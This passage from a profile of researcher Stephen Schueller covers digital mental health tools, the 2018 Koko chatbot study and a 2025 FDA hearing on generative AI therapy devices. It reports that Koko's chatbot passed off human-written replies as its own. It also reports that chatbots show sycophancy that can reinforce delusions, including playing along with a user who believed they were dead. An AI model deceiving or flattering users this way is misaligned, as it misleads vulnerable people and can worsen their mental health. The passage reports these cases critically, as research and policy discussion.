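He has also worked on Help@Hand, a California program in which counties and cities tried digital mental health tools in their public services. An Irvine team evaluated the program, and in 2022 Schueller led the implementation part of the evaluation. Implementation science studies how ordinary services adopt and keep using treatments that work in trials. His Irvine collaborators include Dana Mukamel, Dara Sorkin and Kai Zheng, who co-wrote a 2025 paper with him, according to the publication database AMiner.

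Public services treat many of the people digital tools were supposed to reach, and Schueller thinks the field "has really failed so far" to reach them. He told Rubin that most products suit White English speakers and that the typical research participant is a middle-aged White woman. He expected older people and those with little experience of technology to need some training first, but said they often became the most enthusiastic users afterward.

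He returned to data and trust in *A new era for understanding mental health with smartphone-derived digital traces* (2026), an article about a new platform for processing data from people's phones. He wrote that such data could reveal a good deal about health, but that "trust, transparency and value of information exchange need to be preserved." He had explained the value of information exchange to Rubin with the example of Google Maps. People give the app their location and get directions in return, which is a fair exchange. It's much less clear why a mental health app would need their location.

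Schueller is now president of the Society for Digital Mental Health and directs the dissemination and implementation unit of Irvine's Institute for Clinical and Translational Science. RANZCP lists him as a founding board member of the society and a member of the panel that writes the American Psychological Association's guideline on treating depression. He has also begun a three-year term on the National Academies' Forum for Children's Well-Being, which brings together people from research, health care, government and other fields.

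The November before his appointment, he gave the opening keynote at the forum's summit on digital tools for young people. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology, he said the evidence for digital programs is much weaker for young people than for adults, with far fewer trials and smaller effects. Yet more than half of American teenagers have used an app for their mental health or well-being, according to a 2024 Hopelab report he cited, and the share is higher among those with severe depression or anxiety.

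He had told Rubin that the trouble arises partly because developers often take a program made for adults and change the pictures. He wants them to design programs with teenagers from the start, and he hopes to use his place on the forum to give young people more say in what they are offered.

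## What does he think of AI chatbots for mental health?

Schueller has long held that chatbots might help people, but that they need better evidence and shouldn't replace therapists. He was studying conversational software years before ChatGPT. In 2016 he co-wrote a study of how smartphone assistants respond to questions about mental health and violence. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, a 2026 document from the American Medical Informatics Association, still cites it. Over time his attention has moved from whether a program can sound caring to how regulators should handle programs that people already confide in.

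### Borrowed replies on Koko

Koko was a peer-support service that grew out of Panoply, the site Schueller had helped test at Northwestern. On both, users posted about stressful situations and got supportive replies from others, but Koko used a chatbot to pass the messages along and teach people how to reply. The chatbot didn't comment on the posts itself, and its competitors did little better. Woebot, another mental health chatbot, answered people's negative thoughts with a stock line about having a lot going on.

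Morris, Kouddous and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*, tried to give Koko's chatbot more specific replies. Schueller was the senior author. No program at the time could reliably write such replies from scratch, so the team had the chatbot reuse old ones. Its archive held 72,785 posts and 339,983 replies, after the team had removed abusive content and any reply that its recipient had rated "bad." When a new post came in, the system worked like this:

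1. It picked out the post's most distinctive words, meaning words that were frequent in the post but rare in the archive, and searched for old posts that shared them.
2. It compared the new post with each of these by meaning. The software represented every word as a point in space, with related words close together, and calculated how far the words of one post would have to move to become the words of the other.
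3. If the closest old post was near enough, the chatbot took a well-rated reply to it and showed that to the user, all within about a second.

The chatbot presented the reply as its own idea, and nobody told users that another person had written it. Human peers could still answer the post as usual.

Over about a month in 2016, users rated 3,770 replies from the chatbot and 43,596 from peers. They rated 79.2% of the chatbot's replies "ok" or "good," but were significantly more likely to call a peer's reply "good." The 79.2% somewhat overstates the system's performance, because the team had set the cutoff so that the chatbot would answer only about a tenth of posts, the ones with the closest matches. Every reply it used had been well received in its original conversation, so about a fifth of them failed only because they had moved to a new one. One young man who lacked confidence with a girl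 he liked received advice written for a girl. Other replies mentioned the original writer's own history, such as an eating disorder, which made no sense coming from a program.

Better matching could fix errors like these. The team ran an experiment in January 2018 with 1,284 new users to find out whether people would still prefer a human. All received replies from real peers, but the chatbot told a randomly chosen third that the reply was its own. Of those users, 51.6% rated the reply "good," compared with 60.6% of the users who knew a peer had written it.

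The difference may not be entirely due to the label. The chatbot introduced a peer's reply with "Someone replied to your post," but introduced its own with an apology for being just a robot that was still learning. Morris and colleagues had hoped the apology would make people more lenient, but acknowledge it may have made them more critical. They also couldn't check whether users believed the label. The ratings measured only what people thought of a message, so neither part of the study can show whether the replies made anyone less distressed.

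Morris and colleagues suspected that people are comforted partly by knowing that someone took the trouble to write. They thought it might always be hard, "if not impossible," for a machine to match people at expressing empathy. Large language models have since done better than the researchers predicted, at least in wording. Anthony Becker, a Navy psychiatrist, told a 2025 meeting of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that such systems score high on measures like empathy, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). But better wording may not remove the label effect, which appeared even though people had written every reply. Morris and colleagues also warned in the 2018 paper that users might bond too closely with an empathic program or turn to it in place of friends and family.

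### Doubts in 2022

Four years later, Schueller told Rubin, "I have some questions about the benefit of chatting with a computer program." Chatbots were his main example of a treatment too new for indirect evidence to be enough. He named Woebot, Youper and Wysa, which often drew on established therapy, but he thought talking with software was something new, unlike reading a digital self-help book.

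He had the same doubt about services where human therapists and clients text each other, because he wasn't sure how much of a therapy remains in such brief exchanges. So he objected partly to the format, whether a person or a chatbot was writing. He did see promising evidence for both. For example, the 2018 paper describes an early trial in which students who used Woebot became less depressed, while students who received only information did not. The trial lasted two weeks, too short to show whether the benefit persists.

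Schueller also said he didn't think apps were replacements for therapists. He saw them as "on-ramps and off-ramps" to care. They could introduce someone to the ideas of therapy before a first appointment, or remind them of skills after treatment ended. He agreed with Rubin that people who are suicidal or in crisis shouldn't have to rely on an app alone.

### The 2023 commentary

ChatGPT came out a few months after that interview. Schueller and Morris (2023), in *Clinical Science and Practice in the Age of Generative AI*, a commentary in the *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology*, expected that generative AI could soon deliver self-help programs, perhaps without human supervision. They thought it unlikely to take on the whole role of a therapist and were certain it wouldn't replace therapists entirely. Most of their proposals use it to help the people who provide support:

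- **Feedback for therapists.** Therapists don't seem to get better with experience, possibly because they rarely find out how well they are doing. A language model could read session transcripts and rate how closely a therapist followed a treatment, or how much empathy they showed. Until now researchers have mostly paid people to do this, which is too slow for everyday practice.
- **Help for volunteers.** Peers and hotline workers often have little training in evidence-based methods. Early systems could already rewrite their messages to sound more empathic, and later ones might help with other skills.
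- **More conversational self-help.** Most mental health chatbots in 2023 still followed fixed rules. A generative model could turn a structured single-session program into something closer to a dialogue.
- **Research on therapy itself.** An earlier study had used machine learning to sort what therapists said in real sessions, and found that cognitive and behavioral techniques best predicted improvement. Larger models might identify what works in more detail.

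The second proposal continues the work on Panoply and Koko, and Morris still worked at Koko, so he had a professional interest in it.

Schueller and Morris put avoiding harm first, but said the harm of not using the technology also counts when so many people get no care. They wanted stronger evidence for riskier uses. A generative feature inside a rule-based program, or one that a licensed therapist supervises, might count as low-risk. They warned that even a system that did well in rigorous trials "may fail catastrophically" once the public starts using it.

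Simple arithmetic supports the warning. If a trial of 300 people finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 by a standard statistical rule of thumb, or 10,000 people among a million users. A trial can establish that a chatbot helps on average, but only monitoring after release can detect rare harms. Such monitoring became a large part of what Schueller asked the FDA for two years later.

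### Chatbots and delusions

By 2025 many people were taking their problems to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and journalists had begun to report on "AI psychosis," an informal term for cases where a chatbot seems to have reinforced someone's delusions. In September, Schueller told the Los Angeles radio station LAist that "these technologies are not meant to provide mental health support," according to UC Irvine's *What does it mean for someone to have 'AI psychosis'?* (2025). His remark describes the products' intended purpose but doesn't settle what their makers owe people who use them for support anyway.

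In November, he told the *Los Angeles Times* that chatbots tend toward sycophancy, meaning that they match their answers to a user's views or style of conversation, according to UC Irvine's *Is AI making some people delusional?* (2025). He said this can reinforce an existing delusion and "perhaps" strengthen beliefs that later become delusions, but that there was too little research to predict who is most at risk. Becker described the same tendency to the FDA, and two other speakers there, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, had tested it. They told several chatbots that the user believed he or she was dead, and the chatbots played along.

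### The FDA hearing

On November 6, 2025, Schueller addressed the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disorder. It had authorized more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. It wanted advice on how to judge generative AI devices for mental health. General-purpose chatbots were not the focus of the meeting.

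Schueller took part in the open public hearing as president of the Society for Digital Mental Health. He was not a committee member or one of the eight outside experts listed as speakers in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Agenda* (2025). In the transcript, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he discloses that he is a paid member of the scientific advisory board of Headspace, which makes a meditation and mental health app, and that he has received consulting payments from two drug companies, Boehringer Ingelheim and Otsuka. The society's members include companies as well as researchers, health systems, payers and patient advocates. Companies like these have a direct interest in how strict the FDA's rules are, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong.

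He asked the committee to concentrate on transparency, safety and clinical accountability. He recommended risk-based rules specifically for generative AI that build on the FDA's existing policies for medical software. He said the rules should allow for possible changes to these products after release, and he believed the FDA could set clear processes for model updates, revalidation and performance monitoring.

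Under such rules, a company that replaces the language model underneath its depression chatbot might have to report the change, repeat its safety tests (such as checking how the chatbot responds to someone who mentions suicide), and then track whether users' symptoms or crises get worse. The FDA already has a partial model for this, the predetermined change control plan, in which a company sets out in advance how it will manage future updates. Schueller didn't say which products should count as high-risk or how much evidence each level of risk should require.

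He left the three principles to his colleague Aubrey Shick, the society's liaison, to explain. The details in this table are hers.

| Principle | What Shick asked for |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Plain-language information throughout the product, at the moments when people make decisions, as well as on the label |
| Safety | Clinical validation, human oversight and monitoring after release, in proportion to the risk |
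| Clinical accountability | A stated purpose that the product keeps to, an explanation of every significant update, and AI that adds to the relationship between clinician and patient without replacing it |

Shick wanted the same openness from low-risk wellness apps that the FDA doesn't actively regulate. She pointed to the agency's looser policy for psychiatric apps during the COVID-19 emergency as a model, and said nobody reported significant adverse events under it. That is weak support for a similar policy now, because most mental health chatbots of that period followed written rules, as Schueller and Morris had noted, and couldn't improvise a harmful answer.

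### The case for stricter rules

The strongest challenge came from Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, a think tank that takes no money from entities with a financial stake in its work. Zuckerman, who had worked as a therapist and done research on depression, said that many people can't afford therapy, but that this doesn't make every alternative better than nothing. She wanted randomized trials with control groups, because depression often rises and falls without treatment, and she asked how anyone could run such a trial on a device that changes daily or weekly. In the question session, she said she thought evaluating a constantly changing product was "impossible," and that the FDA wouldn't have the staff for it even if it could be done.

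Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said the FDA too often approves a product and promises to study it later. He wanted companies to test how a chatbot's behavior drifts over time before the agency lets them sell it. He also warned that FDA authorization can make it harder for injured customers to sue the company. Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash, argued instead that labeling and transparency were enough for wellness products and that stricter rules would hold back innovation.

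Schueller didn't respond to any of them. His statement was a recording, nobody asked him a question, and he didn't speak in the question session. His earlier work contains a partial answer to Zuckerman. At Northwestern, he and his colleagues had proposed testing apps continuously as they change, or holding an app's main principles fixed during a trial while the details improve. A company can also use one version of a model throughout a study, so "impossible" is too strong. But a chatbot's main principles are harder to pin down than a food diary's, because a new model can change every sentence the chatbot produces. Her point about staffing is harder to answer, and continuous monitoring would make the staffing problem worse.

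The committee was fairly close to Schueller on the structure of the rules and closer to his critics on evidence. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members took a risk-based view and were more comfortable with a chatbot for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They wanted monitoring after release and a clear statement that the user isn't talking to a human therapist. They also called for long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, and doubted that a waiting list was a good enough comparison. For children and adolescents, they wanted products designed for each age group and large trials by specialists.

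### A pathway of the wrong size

Schueller's criticism was more pointed two months later, in a *JAMA* article on chatbots and mental health. He said some companies had tried to do the right thing and failed because "the regulatory pathway isn't sized right for them," as quoted in UC Irvine's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). He and Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher who had been one of the invited experts, both said chatbots are very different from the products the FDA usually regulates.

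Testimony at the hearing suggests what he may have had in mind. Grace Chang, whose company Kintsugi screens people's voices for depression, said it took about seven years to get from a prototype to live use, and that a single round of FDA review could take more than 100 days. A language model can be out of date by then. Jacobson pointed out that the FDA tends to consider products one disorder at a time, although most people with a mental health problem have more than one. His own chatbot, Therabot, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list in a randomized trial, but it took more than 100 people and over 100,000 hours to build. Few startups could afford both that much work and a long review.

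Schueller thinks the process is too cumbersome for companies, while Zuckerman thinks the agency is too small for the job. A simpler process would help with both problems, but only if it still caught dangerous products, and Schueller hasn't said which requirements he would drop. Keeping the current process also has risks, because a company that finds the medical route too slow can call its chatbot a wellness product and avoid most of the scrutiny. Zuckerman argued that the distinction between wellness and medical products means little to someone whose ordinary stress is turning into a crisis.

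Many people use chatbots that fall into neither category. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. The FDA's advisers had wanted specially designed products and large trials for that age group first.
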